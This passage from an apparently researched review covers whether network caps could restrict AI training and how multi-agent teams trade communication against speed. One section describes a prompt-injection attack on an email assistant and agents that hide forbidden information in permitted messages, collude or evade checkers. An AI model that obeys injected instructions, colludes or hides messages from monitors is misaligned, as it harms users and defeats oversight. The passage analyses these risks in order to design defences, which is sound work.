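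Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their test was small. Each model fitted on one or two chips, whereas companies often spread a single model over dozens. They didn't test research experiments, which use a large share of the chips at AI companies, or other uses such as weather simulation. Their monitoring software also runs on the inspected company's own machines, and the company could falsify the readings, so they consider secure versions essential before a treaty relies on the limit.

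Sarbakysh and Moskvin's more fundamental doubt is about kinds of training they left out. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the scores. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference, and little goes into conventional training. Another method updates only a small fraction of the weights, so it has much less to synchronise. They don't know whether a limit would prevent either one. Scher and Thiergart raise the related possibility that most of the cost of training might one day go into generating text for models to learn from. Generating text is also inference, so a cap that doesn't cover inference wouldn't restrict it.

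This matters because developers already use such methods to make models more capable after pre-training, the first phase of training. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, expect this later phase to be especially well suited to slow links. They also report that low-communication methods often reduce synchronisation by a factor of up to 500 but still need just as many chips.

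Researchers disagree about whether the gap will last. Scher and Thiergart think better methods are unlikely to close it completely, though they expect inspectors will have to lower the cap over time. Others are more doubtful. Ansari quotes Ramiah and colleagues as calling the long-term usefulness of networking limits "increasingly questionable". The prototype can't settle this, because it shows only that one low-communication method, on one small model, still produced far more traffic than inference. But it is good evidence that a cap would obstruct pre-training as developers do it now.

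### Splitting dangerous capabilities among agents

In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) propose dividing AI systems for a different reason. They worry that because a single model can now read private data, write code, plan over long periods and contact the outside world, the model that does the user's work may also have everything it needs to cause harm. They would replace it with a team of agents, each with limits on its information, computing power, authority or available actions. One agent might plan, another retrieve documents, another write code and another check the results.

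Proponents of divided systems argue that many harms need several capabilities at once. If no single agent has them all, the harm can happen only if agents pass something through an interface between them, where designers can log, filter, slow or block it. The system's safety then no longer depends entirely on one model having good intentions or good judgement.

Suppose an email assistant can read its owner's mail, browse the web and send messages. An attacker could hide instructions on a web page, and if the assistant mistook them for its owner's, it might send private mail to the attacker. Hyland and colleagues would give the three abilities to three separate agents. The agent that reads mail could pass on only agreed kinds of summaries. The agent that browses the web would work in isolation, and the agent that sends messages would receive only approved text. A fourth agent would check what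 passed between them. The hidden instructions might still fool the browsing agent, but it would have no private mail to reveal and no way to send any.

A bandwidth cap alone would do little here, because the secrets people most want to protect are often tiny. A 16-digit card number takes 54 bits, which even a link of 1 kilobit per second can send in about a twentieth of a second. A cap works much better for model weights because they are so large. A thief copying Llama 3.1 405B at 1 MB per second would need more than nine days, during which someone may notice. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth to protect its weights. The email assistant's interface has to restrict what the messages contain, and slowing them down is at most an extra precaution.

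Hyland and colleagues don't expect the division to make the system much less useful. They think agents can divide work and check one another's results, as people in companies and laboratories do, and so achieve things that none could alone. The method should work best when an answer is easier to check than to produce. A general model could also work out how to do a task and pass the procedure to a narrower agent, which would repeat it without the general model's wider permissions.

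Dividing the system should also make it easier to inspect. Each agent has a contract that specifies the kind of output it must produce from a given kind of input. Checking that a piece of code passes its tests, or that a document supports a claim, is much simpler than certifying everything a general model might do. When something goes wrong, reviewers can use a log to see which agents proposed, approved and carried out the action.

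The weak point is the step from safe parts to a safe whole, as Hyland and colleagues acknowledge. If P₁ to Pₙ are the contracts of the individual agents and G is the property that the whole system should have, then in general:

P₁ and P₂ and … and Pₙ does not imply G

If a company gives ten purchasing agents a limit of $1,000 each but wants the system to spend no more than $5,000, every agent can keep to its own limit while the team spends $10,000. Someone has to prove that the rules for combining the agents preserve the system-wide limit, and Hyland and colleagues list proofs of this kind among the open problems. They write that, until such proofs exist, modularity is "an engineering heuristic rather than a safety guarantee".

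They also concede that agents may recombine capabilities the designer had separated, by delegating work to one another through a series of requests. Agents may also hide forbidden information in permitted messages, or they may collude, which Hyland and colleagues consider especially serious when the agents share goals or training data. A designer therefore has to examine the whole network of permitted exchanges, because these problems don't show up in a list of what each agent can do on its own.

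Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 10% of dangerous messages and their errors are independent, only 1% will get past both. If they are copies of one model, they may miss the same messages, and 10% will still get past.

Both proposals need a limit that blocks one kind of work and allows another. The cap on chips works only if training needs much more communication than inference, and the divided team works only if interfaces that block harmful tasks still allow useful ones. Researchers have estimated that, with standard methods, training needs at least 100,000 times as much communication as inference. Hyland and colleagues offer no comparable figure for divided teams, and their paper reports no experiments. They call for benchmarks that compare divided systems with single models on the same tasks and budgets, which would show how much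 useful work is lost when the interfaces are strict enough to prevent harm.

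## The case that caps only raise the price: training over slow links

People who think caps only raise the price of training argue that most of the data that replicas exchange is redundant, so developers can send a small fraction of it and still get a model that is almost as good. Since 2023, researchers have tested this on models with up to 72 billion weights, some trained over ordinary internet connections.

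### Where the 5,000 years come from

Epoch AI's 5,000-year estimate for training over home connections, at eight days for each of 235,000 updates, is a good place to start, because developers can change several of the numbers behind it. The number of updates comes from DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million. The eight days come from sending and receiving 32 bits for every weight:

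2 × 671 billion weights × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per update

With the same method and connection, a model could have only about 600 million weights if each exchange had to finish within ten minutes.

A developer who can't get a faster link can still have the replicas exchange data less often, send fewer weights in each message, and use fewer bits for each weight. These reductions multiply, so exchanging data a hundred times less often, in messages a tenth of the size, would cut the 5,000 years to five.

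### Exchanging data less often

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the method on which most later work builds. The name stands for "distributed low-communication". Each round of training has five steps:

1. All replicas start with the same weights, θ.
2. Each replica trains alone on its own share of the data for H steps, typically several hundred. Nothing crosses the slow links during this time.
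3. Each replica r subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The result is its pseudo-gradient: Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ
4. The replicas exchange their pseudo-gradients and compute the average, Δ.
5. An outer update changes the shared weights, and the next round begins from there:

m ← βm + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm)

Here α sets the size of the outer step. The momentum, m, is a running total of past averages that fades at a rate set by β. It makes the weights move further in directions where the replicas' updates have agreed for several rounds.

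Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. With no momentum and α = 1, the new shared weight is 0.92, the average of the two replicas' weights. If a replica moves a weight up and then back down during its 500 steps, the movements cancel and the replica doesn't have to send them.

With H set to 1 and simple update rules, the method is ordinary data-parallel training. At the other extreme, the replicas train separately and average their weights once at the end. Douillard and colleagues found that averaging only once works less well, so the useful settings lie in between.

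A pseudo-gradient has as many entries as a gradient, so this method reduces communication only by sending updates less often. With 500 local steps, the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example would fall to about ten.

In the main test, after a period of ordinary training, eight replicas of a model with 150 million weights exchanged data every 500 steps, 128 times in total. The final model had a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Data-parallel training with the same amount of computing and 500 times as much communication reached 15.30. A single machine that made eight times as many updates reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

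The replicas didn't need similar data either. The result was about as good when the researchers sorted the text by subject and gave each replica a different cluster as when they divided the text randomly, even though the different subjects should have pulled the weights in different directions.

### Spreading out the traffic

DiLoCo reduces total traffic but sends it in bursts. Every few hundred steps, each replica sends a message the size of the whole model, and the chips stand idle until the exchange finishes. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to deal with this.

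One method divides the model into fragments of three layers and synchronises them at different times. With two fragments and 100 local steps, for example, the replicas would synchronise one fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. Each fragment still gets 100 steps of local training between synchronisations, but the replicas never send the whole model at once. For a model with 24 layers, this cuts peak traffic to an eighth of what sending the whole model would require.

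The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the averaged update arrives, each replica has moved on, so it blends its current weights with the new shared ones:

θ ← wθ(local) + (1 − w)θ(shared)

Setting w to 0.5 gives them equal weight. Letting the replicas train for up to ten steps before receiving the update raised the prediction error by less than 0.2%. The method therefore tolerates latency as well as low bandwidth, since the replicas can keep training for several steps while an exchange completes.

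Finally, they cut each value in the message to 4 bits. One bit gives the sign and the other three give a power of two, so each value encodes the direction and rough size of one weight's change. The replicas add up the values they receive at full precision, which stops rounding errors from building up in the sum.

They tested the combination on a model with a billion weights, trained on 250 billion tokens using two replicas that synchronised each fragment every 100 steps. The table compares the results with those of ordinary data-parallel training. Loss, the logarithm of perplexity, is another measure of prediction error. The training times are estimates.

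| | Data-parallel | Streaming DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchanged | 4,418 TB | 11 TB |
| Hours with unlimited bandwidth | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| Hours at 1 Gbit/s | 1,097 | 8.75 |
| Loss | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 53.9% | 54.2% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 44.2% | 41.9% |

The slow link makes ordinary training about 160 times slower but adds only 30% to Streaming DiLoCo's training time, so the effect of a cap depends heavily on the method.

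Larger models don't necessarily need faster links, either. In a simulation by Douillard and colleagues, keeping the chips busy 95% of the time took links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second for models with 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion weights, while data-parallel training needed 100, 200 and 300, respectively. As a model grows, the computing time for each step increases faster than the size of the messages, which leaves more time to send them.

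In Epoch AI's example, exchanging 4-bit values every 100 steps, instead of 32-bit values every step, would cut the traffic 800-fold and reduce the 5,000 years to between six and seven.

### Sending only the largest changes

DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo both send a value for every weight. When Douillard and colleagues tried leaving some out, the model got noticeably worse. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) presents SparseLoCo, an algorithm that avoids this problem. In the paper's tests, it closely matched ordinary training while sending about 3% of the values.

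Each replica keeps a record, e, of changes it has not yet sent. After its H local steps, it does the following:

e ← βe + Δᵣ (add the new pseudo-gradient to what was left over)

s = Q(top-k(e)) (pick the k largest entries and round them)

e ← e − s (keep the rest for later)

θ ← θ − α × (the average of s over all replicas)

Here β gradually shrinks old leftovers, and Q rounds each value to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits. Keeping a record of what the message left out is called error feedback.

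Suppose local training changes three weights by 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05 per round, and a replica may send only one value each round. With β at 0.95 and rounding ignored, the replica sends 0.50 in the first round. In the second, the leftover for the second weight has grown to 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.585, so the replica sends that instead. The third weight's small changes add up until the replica sends their accumulated value in round 18.

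Sarfi and colleagues attribute the failure of earlier attempts to combining this kind of selection with DiLoCo's momentum. They suspect the momentum kept pushing the model along the few directions with the largest entries, which then dominated later updates. SparseLoCo has no separate momentum term, but its record of unsent changes has a similar effect because it also carries information forward from earlier rounds.

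The comparison of methods used a model with 512 million weights, eight replicas, 10 billion tokens and 15 local steps. Each total in the table is the message size multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Exchanges | Message size | Total per replica | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel | 2,445 | 1,020 MB | 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of values | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
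| SparseLoCo, 0.78% of values | 163 | 5.5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo came within 0.01 of ordinary training while sending nearly 900 times less data. It also did better than DiLoCo, which sent 30 times as much as SparseLoCo. Sarfi and colleagues suggest that dropping the small values may reduce interference between replicas. If so, much of the data DiLoCo sent was harmful to training.

The same experiments show that the redundancy is limited. Sending each value in 2 bits gave the same loss as sending it in 32, but with 1 bit the loss jumped from 2.70 to 4.79. The choice of values also mattered. When the replicas picked 3.12% of the values at random, the loss was 2.98. So a model can learn from a very small message if the sender chooses the contents well, but below some size it learns much less.

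### Splitting the model itself

All these methods assume that each replica can hold the whole model. When it can't, developers split the model by layers across several machines, and activations have to cross the slow links. Local steps don't help, because later layers can't start until the activations arrive. Compression errors are also more damaging, because a distortion in the activations at one boundary passes through every later layer and then affects the gradients on the way back.

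Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, avoid such errors by building the model so that there is less to send. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the activations it received instead of replacing them. The activations at any point are therefore the token's starting values plus everything the layers have added. The researchers restrict these additions to a small number of directions, k, out of the d dimensions available. Every machine stores the same table of directions, U, so the sender only has to transmit k numbers per token:

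Z = (X − P − T)U

The receiver then recovers the full list:

X = ZUᵀ + P + T

X is the list of activations, P encodes the token's position, and T is a fixed part of the token's starting values, which each machine can look up. With 4,096 activations per token, hundredfold compression would leave about 41 numbers. Recovery is exact because the additions contain nothing outside those directions. The gradients sent back between the machines can be compressed the same way.

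Ramasinghe and colleagues report that this matched ordinary training over links of 80 megabits per second. The drawback is a less flexible model. *ResBM* (2026) mainly criticizes the restriction for applying to every layer before the last boundary, even layers that aren't next to a boundary. It proposes instead adding a small compressor and decompressor at each boundary and leaving the layers unchanged.

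Researchers also disagree about whether ordinary activations contain much redundancy. Ramasinghe and colleagues think they don't, which is why they changed the model, while *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) treats them as highly redundant. Either way, compression works well enough for a real training run. In *Agora* (2026), Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues describe how 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. They split the model into seven stages, so nobody needed to hold all of it. The model's loss stayed close to that of a conventional run. The run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a data-centre baseline, so it needed about 1.6 times as much computing power for the same work.

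*Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) describes a way to combine the two approaches. Small machines in a group compress activations so that the group can act as one replica, which then exchanges pseudo-gradients with other replicas.

### Covenant-72B

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues reported the largest test so far in *Covenant-72B* (March 2026). They used SparseLoCo to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet links. Up to 20 replicas contributed to each update, and at least 70 participants took part over the run. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. A program checked the contributions, partly by testing whether they reduced the model's loss, and chose which to include.

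SparseLoCo divides the weights into chunks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest changes from each. Every value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to say which of the 4,096 positions it belongs to, since 2¹² is 4,096. The compression is then:

Full message: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits per chunk

Compressed message: 64 × 14 = 896 bits per chunk

131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

The replicas also trained for 30 steps between exchanges, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged full 32-bit gradients at every step. Most of each compressed message consists of positions. Lidin and colleagues calculate that each position needs at least 7.36 bits, so a more efficient code could shorten the message further, but they kept the 12-bit version because it was simpler and faster to process.

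Each round had 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet, had only 10 billion weights, but each exchange took 8.3 minutes because the training used DiLoCo and sent every value, at 8 bits each.

The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the speeds that Lidin and colleagues give, at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At 14 bits per value, a message is about 2 GB, which would take nearly two and a half minutes to upload. Downloading the messages of 19 other replicas would take another ten minutes. The links may have been faster than stated, or the messages smaller. Even with the longer times, the chips would have been busy more than 60% of the time, so the run would still have been practical. But a cap of 1 MB per second, as in Sarbakysh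 and Moskvin's prototype, would stretch each round to about eleven hours.

Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model with two models of similar size trained in conventional data centres. K2, from the LLM360 project, has 65 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B was trained on 2 trillion. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with no examples in the prompt.

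| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| Hard science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
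| Elementary science facts (OpenBookQA) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |

Covenant-72B beat both models on two tests and trailed both on four. Most of the gaps were a few percentage points. Its results were more uneven after it was trained further as a chatbot. It solved 26.3% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 19.1% for K2's chatbot, but only 63.9% of a set of school-level problems, compared with 79.0% for K2's.

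This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of slow links, because the models also differ in their data and training recipes. Near the end of training, Covenant-72B scored 62.5 on MMLU, below both of the other models. Its lead came from a final phase on about 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text, which included many examples of instructions and answers. Slow links could have lowered its score by a few points that the better data then made up, but we can't tell from the table. A fair test would need a second run of the same size with the same data and fast links, which Sarfi and colleagues consider too expensive to be practical.

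The baselines are also old. Meta released LLaMA-2-70B in 2023, and developers have since trained far better models on much more text. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on more than 13 times as many tokens as Covenant-72B. So the comparison is good evidence that developers can train a competent model of this size over the internet, but it doesn't show that they could match the best current models this way.

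In a more direct comparison from Google DeepMind, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Gemma 4 models averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks when trained with a newer version of DiLoCo, and 64.4% with data-parallel training. In simulations with eight data centres, the new version needed 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198. The team also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Those links are much slower than links inside a data centre, but dozens of times faster than a home connection.

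### What developers still have to pay for

With Covenant-72B's settings, the communication in Epoch AI's 5,000-year example would take a little over a year. This estimate assumes a model nearly ten times as large could be trained with the same compression, which nobody has shown. It also includes only one incoming message per exchange. With 20 replicas, each would have to download 19 messages per exchange, so it would need a download speed of about 1.1 gigabits per second to keep up, unless a server combined the messages first.

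Slow links also don't make the hardware cheaper. Each Covenant-72B replica ran on at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. DiLoCo needs extra memory too, because each replica stores the last shared weights and the momentum alongside its own working copy. Douillard and colleagues put the increase at 66% over data-parallel training. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of this extra data in a computer's ordinary memory, so a model with 100 billion weights needs only 2% more of the fast memory on the chips.

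Computing is the largest cost. Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train leading models such as Grok 4, and Covenant-72B falls in the same range. The largest active network at the time, which was training Covenant-72B, had about a 300th of the computing power of a leading data centre.

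The computing used in training runs over the internet has grown about twentyfold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, given how many chips catching up would take. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could at its peak have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days, but not one on the scale of today's leading models.

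This obstacle applies to people who still have to gather the chips. A government that wanted to break an agreement on AI would already have a data centre full of them, and the capped links would be its main obstacle.

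## The case that it depends on how the task divides

Training over slow links works because each replica can run hundreds of useful steps before it needs data from the others. Many tasks don't divide this way, so on the third view, the effect of a communication cap depends on the task.

*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise version of this view for language-model agents. Like work in communication complexity, it proves results about what a team can compute when each agent sees only part of the input. But it also counts every step of the agents' reasoning, while communication complexity ignores how much Alice and Bob compute between messages.

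### Counting work as well as messages

The model divides an input of N tokens equally among w agents, with no overlap. All the agents run the same transformer. Transformers rely on attention, a mechanism that lets them draw on any earlier token in their context, the text currently available to them.

At each step, an agent produces one token. It can add the token to its own working notes, called a chain of thought, or send it to one or all of the other agents. An agent can receive only one token per step, and that token joins its context. A longer message counts as several one-token messages. One agent acts as manager, and its last token is the team's answer.

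Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measure three costs:

- Depth is the length of the longest sequence of steps in which each step has to wait for the one before. It stands for the time taken.
- Size is the number of steps that all the agents take together, or the total work.
- The communication budget is the number of steps in which an agent sends a message. A broadcast counts once.

Reading the input adds nothing to these quantities, because a transformer processes all its input tokens at once. The table shows how the quantities grow for three tasks, leaving out constant factors. "Constant" means the quantity stays the same however large the input and the team become.

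| Task | Time | Total work | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up one fact | constant | w | constant |
| Tracking a changing state | N/w + log w | N | w |
| Following k linked facts (worst case) | k | w × k | k |

### Looking up one fact

Suppose each agent has part of a long telephone directory and knows whose number to find. Each can search its part almost instantly, because one layer of the transformer attaches each number to the name before it and the next layer finds the matching name. The agent that has the number sends it to the manager, and the others send nothing. Ten thousand agents need no more time or messages than ten, so a team can search a directory far too long for any one agent to read. A cap would hinder this search only if it blocked almost all communication.

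This works only if the agents holding the directory know the question. Chu and Shen (2026) tested this in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* by giving one agent an error code and another a table listing a yes-or-no decision for each of 16 or 64 codes. Messages could total at most 64 tokens. When the table holder knew the code, the team was right in all 100 cases. When it didn't know the code and sent as many entries as would fit, the team was right in 74. When the other agent sent the code first, the team was again right in all 100.

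Asking first lost its advantage when Chu and Shen packed the table into a compact code, because the whole table then fitted into the message. A table of 1,024 entries fitted into 256 tokens, but the agent reading it got 3 of 25 cases wrong until the researchers gave it eight times as much room to reason. The team that asked first needed 64 tokens and got all 25 right without the extra room.

### Tracking a changing state

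Many tasks involve keeping track of something as it changes, such as the pieces on a chessboard or the variables in a running program. The simplest example is parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Every 1 flips the answer, so a system has to read every bit.

To compute parity, a single transformer needs a chain of thought that grows in proportion to the length of the string, according to a proof that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues build on. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found a similar pattern for step-by-step problems in general. A chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little to what a transformer can compute, while a chain that grows in proportion to the input's length adds more.

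A team can divide the counting and then merge the results in pairs. Suppose the string 11100100 is split among four agents, who hold 11, 10, 01 and 00. Each agent records 0 if its piece has an even number of 1s and 1 if the number is odd, so their results are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The first agent sends its result to the second, which combines the two and gets 1. Meanwhile, the third sends its result to the fourth, which also gets 1. The second then sends its 1 to the fourth, which combines the two and gets 0, meaning even. This is correct, since the string has four 1s.

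With 1,024 bits and 32 agents, each agent first works through 32 bits. Five rounds of merging then reduce 32 results to one:

1,024 ÷ 32 + log₂ 32 = 32 + 5 = 37 steps

A single agent would need about 1,024 steps, so the team is roughly 28 times as fast. It sends 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 messages. The step counts are approximate, since sending a result and combining it might count as separate steps. The same formula gives the figures for other teams:

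| Agents | Steps | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0 |
| 2 | 513 | 1 |
| 8 | 131 | 7 |
| 32 | 37 | 31 |
| 128 | 15 | 127 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 1,023 |

The returns shrink quickly. Going from 128 agents to 1,024 saves four steps and takes 896 more messages.

Every agent except the manager has to send at least one message, because changing a single bit in any agent's part changes the answer. A cap on the number of messages therefore limits how many agents can help. If the cap is seven, the developer can still get the answer by dividing the string among eight agents, but it will take about 131 steps instead of 37.

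The route that messages take also affects the time. If all the agents reported directly to one manager, the manager would have to receive 31 results one at a time, and the total would rise to about 63 steps. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues criticize existing systems in which many workers report to a single manager for other reasons, namely that everything must fit into the manager's context and that the manager may make mistakes when it combines many responses. They suggest having agents combine summaries in stages instead.

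Merging works because an agent can summarise its part without knowing what came before, and because the summary is short (one bit for parity). Following five balls as someone swaps them between five bins involves 120 possible rearrangements, so a summary needs seven bits. With a thousand balls and bins, it could need about 8,500 bits. The proof applies only when the number of possible states stays fixed as the input grows.

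### Following linked facts

To answer "Who is the supervisor of the boss of John?", a team has to find John's boss before it can look for that person's supervisor. The manager asks every agent who John's boss is, and the agent with that fact replies "Mary". The manager then asks every agent who Mary's supervisor is. A chain of 20 links takes 20 questions and 20 answers, one after another, however many agents there are. Larger teams also do more work, because every agent searches its facts for every question.

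In the worst case no team can do much better, because the facts may alternate between two agents. The task then resembles pointer chasing, and a similar two-party lower bound shows that the agents must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to k. But if one agent held all the facts in the chain, it could follow the chain alone and send a single message. A developer who knows which facts belong together can therefore avoid much of the communication by storing them with the same agent.

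The result that extra agents give no speedup also depends on how narrow the channel is. It follows from the same reasoning as the cut inequality. The agents need to exchange a certain number of bits, but each token carries only a few, and each agent sends one token per step. If each message could carry more bits, the lower bound on the time would fall.

Inside a single transformer, the channel is wide, because all positions in the text can exchange information at every layer. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that a transformer can then follow k links, in a closely related task, with about log₂ k + 2 layers, so twenty links take six layers. It needs so few because it can join pairs of links into two-step links, then pairs of those into four-step links, and so on. A team of agents might be able to do the same if they could exchange large parts of their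 fact tables at each step.

When agents do follow the links one at a time, they exchange very little data. Forty single-token messages at 17 bits each total 680 bits, which a channel of 1 kilobit per second could carry in less than a second. A delay of ten seconds per message would make the exchange take nearly seven minutes. A limit on the number of messages, or a long delay, therefore matters far more here than a cap on bandwidth.

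### What a team can gain over one agent

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove two results that apply to every task in their model. One is that a single agent needs at most a constant factor more total work than a team. To prove it, they construct an agent that simulates each team member in turn. It writes a member's name, then the token that member would have produced, attending only to what that member would have seen. This roughly doubles the number of tokens.

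A team can therefore reduce the time a task takes, but not the total work. Since w agents can take at most w steps at once, the time must also be at least the total work divided by w. Apart from constant factors, 32 agents can be at most 32 times as fast as one.

The other result is that if a team can solve a task with a constant number of messages, no matter how many agents share the input, then a single agent can solve it in a constant number of steps. If each agent in the team gets just one token of the input, each has only a small, fixed amount to do. A single transformer with some extra layers could do all those small jobs at once while reading the input. It would then need only a constant number of steps to work through the messages.

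So for parity, a team can't keep getting faster as it grows unless it also sends more messages. Two agents need only one message to halve the time, but each further halving takes about twice as many messages. A fixed cap on the number of messages would therefore limit the speed-up for parity to a fixed factor, but it wouldn't affect lookup.

Adding agents that work separately is a poor substitute for communication. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues consider a team in which every agent sees the whole string and the agents only vote at the end. If the team must always get the parity of N bits right in a number of steps that grows only with log N, the number of agents has to grow almost exponentially with a power of N. If the agents can exchange messages, N agents are enough. This comparison assumes a tight time limit, because one agent that sees the whole string can find its parity in about N steps.

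### Tests with pretrained models

The proofs show what a transformer could do with ideal weights. To see whether existing models behave similarly, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and used EXAONE 3.5 32B in some tests. They described each agent's role in its prompt and used a fixed program to control which agents sent messages to which. For comparison, they also gave eight agents the whole problem each and had them vote on the answer.

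The lookup test used Chain-of-Agents, a method in which workers each read one part of a text and report to a manager. In the final version of the paper, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026) hid a sentence about what to do in San Francisco among 10,000 to 100,000 words of essays. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they tried 11 text lengths and 11 positions for the sentence, with ten attempts at each combination. Voting agents found the answer 94% of the time on average, and the divided team 99.6%. At 100,000 words, the voting agents' accuracy fell to about 73%, while the divided team was right every time. In an earlier test with lists of up to 512 key-value pairs, voting did about as well as the divided team, and sometimes better.

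The parity task used strings of 16 to 512 bits. Teams that merged their results in stages were the most accurate, and their lead grew as the strings got longer. The team with a single manager also lost less accuracy than the voters on longer strings. The time fell as the agents exchanged more messages, as predicted, but rose slightly when they exchanged very many. The models kept repeating the question and explaining the procedure, which added a roughly fixed number of tokens to every exchange.

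For linked facts, the researchers used 100, 200 or 500 statements such as "Paula is the boss of Mary" and questions with 4 to 20 links. Asking one question at a time usually beat voting, especially with many facts or long chains. Voting sometimes did better with four links, perhaps because each extra exchange adds another chance of a mistake. The time rose with the number of links, as the theory predicts, and so did the amount of work. With 20 facts per worker, 500 facts needed 25 workers, so a 20-link question took 500 worker responses, compared with eight for a vote.

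These tests support the predicted patterns better than the exact amounts of communication and time. The lookup bound holds only if agents that find nothing stay silent, but the prompts told every worker to reply, if only with "NOT_FOUND", so the number of messages grew with the number of workers. In a test that tracked balls in bins, the prompts had each worker start from the previous worker's final positions. That makes the work sequential, so the test can show a gain in accuracy but not the gain in speed that merging is supposed to bring.

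The theory also assumes agents that never make mistakes. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues calculate what happens to parity when they do. If each of M operations goes wrong independently with probability ε, the final answer is wrong with probability:

(1 − (1 − 2ε)^M) ÷ 2

Two mistakes cancel out, so the answer is wrong only when the number of mistakes is odd. In the example with 1,024 bits, 32 agents each find the parity of one part, and the team then combines the results in 31 merges, for a total of 63 operations. With an error rate of 1% per operation, the team is wrong 36% of the time. At 0.1%, it is wrong about 6% of the time. Splitting the work among more agents saves time but adds merges that can go wrong.

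The models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. The researchers left out reasoning models, which produce long chains of thought before answering, because these tend to choose their own strategy and many hide the chain, which makes their steps hard to measure. More capable models should make fewer mistakes and get closer to the ideal accuracy, but they would still have to send the messages that the lower bounds require.

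### How well the model fits real teams

The assumption that agents hold separate parts of the input excludes some common designs, such as debates, in which several agents receive the same problem and criticise one another's answers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues argue that such methods reduce random errors without extending what the agents can compute. Similarly, *PACE* (2026) argues that communication can't add information when every agent has the same prompt. Communication may still help agents notice mistakes, so capping it could hurt a debating team in ways that this model doesn't measure.

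The model also divides the input into equal parts, while a real team might give one agent most of the relevant material. That could greatly reduce the amount of communication needed, as it does when one agent holds a whole chain of facts. The worst-case bounds apply most directly when the developer can't tell in advance which pieces belong together.

A more serious objection concerns the claim that one agent can replace a team. The single agent must fit the entire input and everyone's notes into its context, and developers often divide a task precisely because it won't fit. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculate what an agent pays for limited room. They study a computation with n steps that needs its earlier results again in a scrambled order. If the agent has room for C results in its context and S in outside storage, the number of times it must run the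 model grows in proportion to:

n² ÷ (C + S) + n

Leaving out constant factors, a computation with 1,000 steps takes about 11,000 runs if the agent can store 100 results, and 2,000 if it can store 1,000. An agent with too little memory has to keep recalculating results it could not store, so a team with more total memory might do less work.

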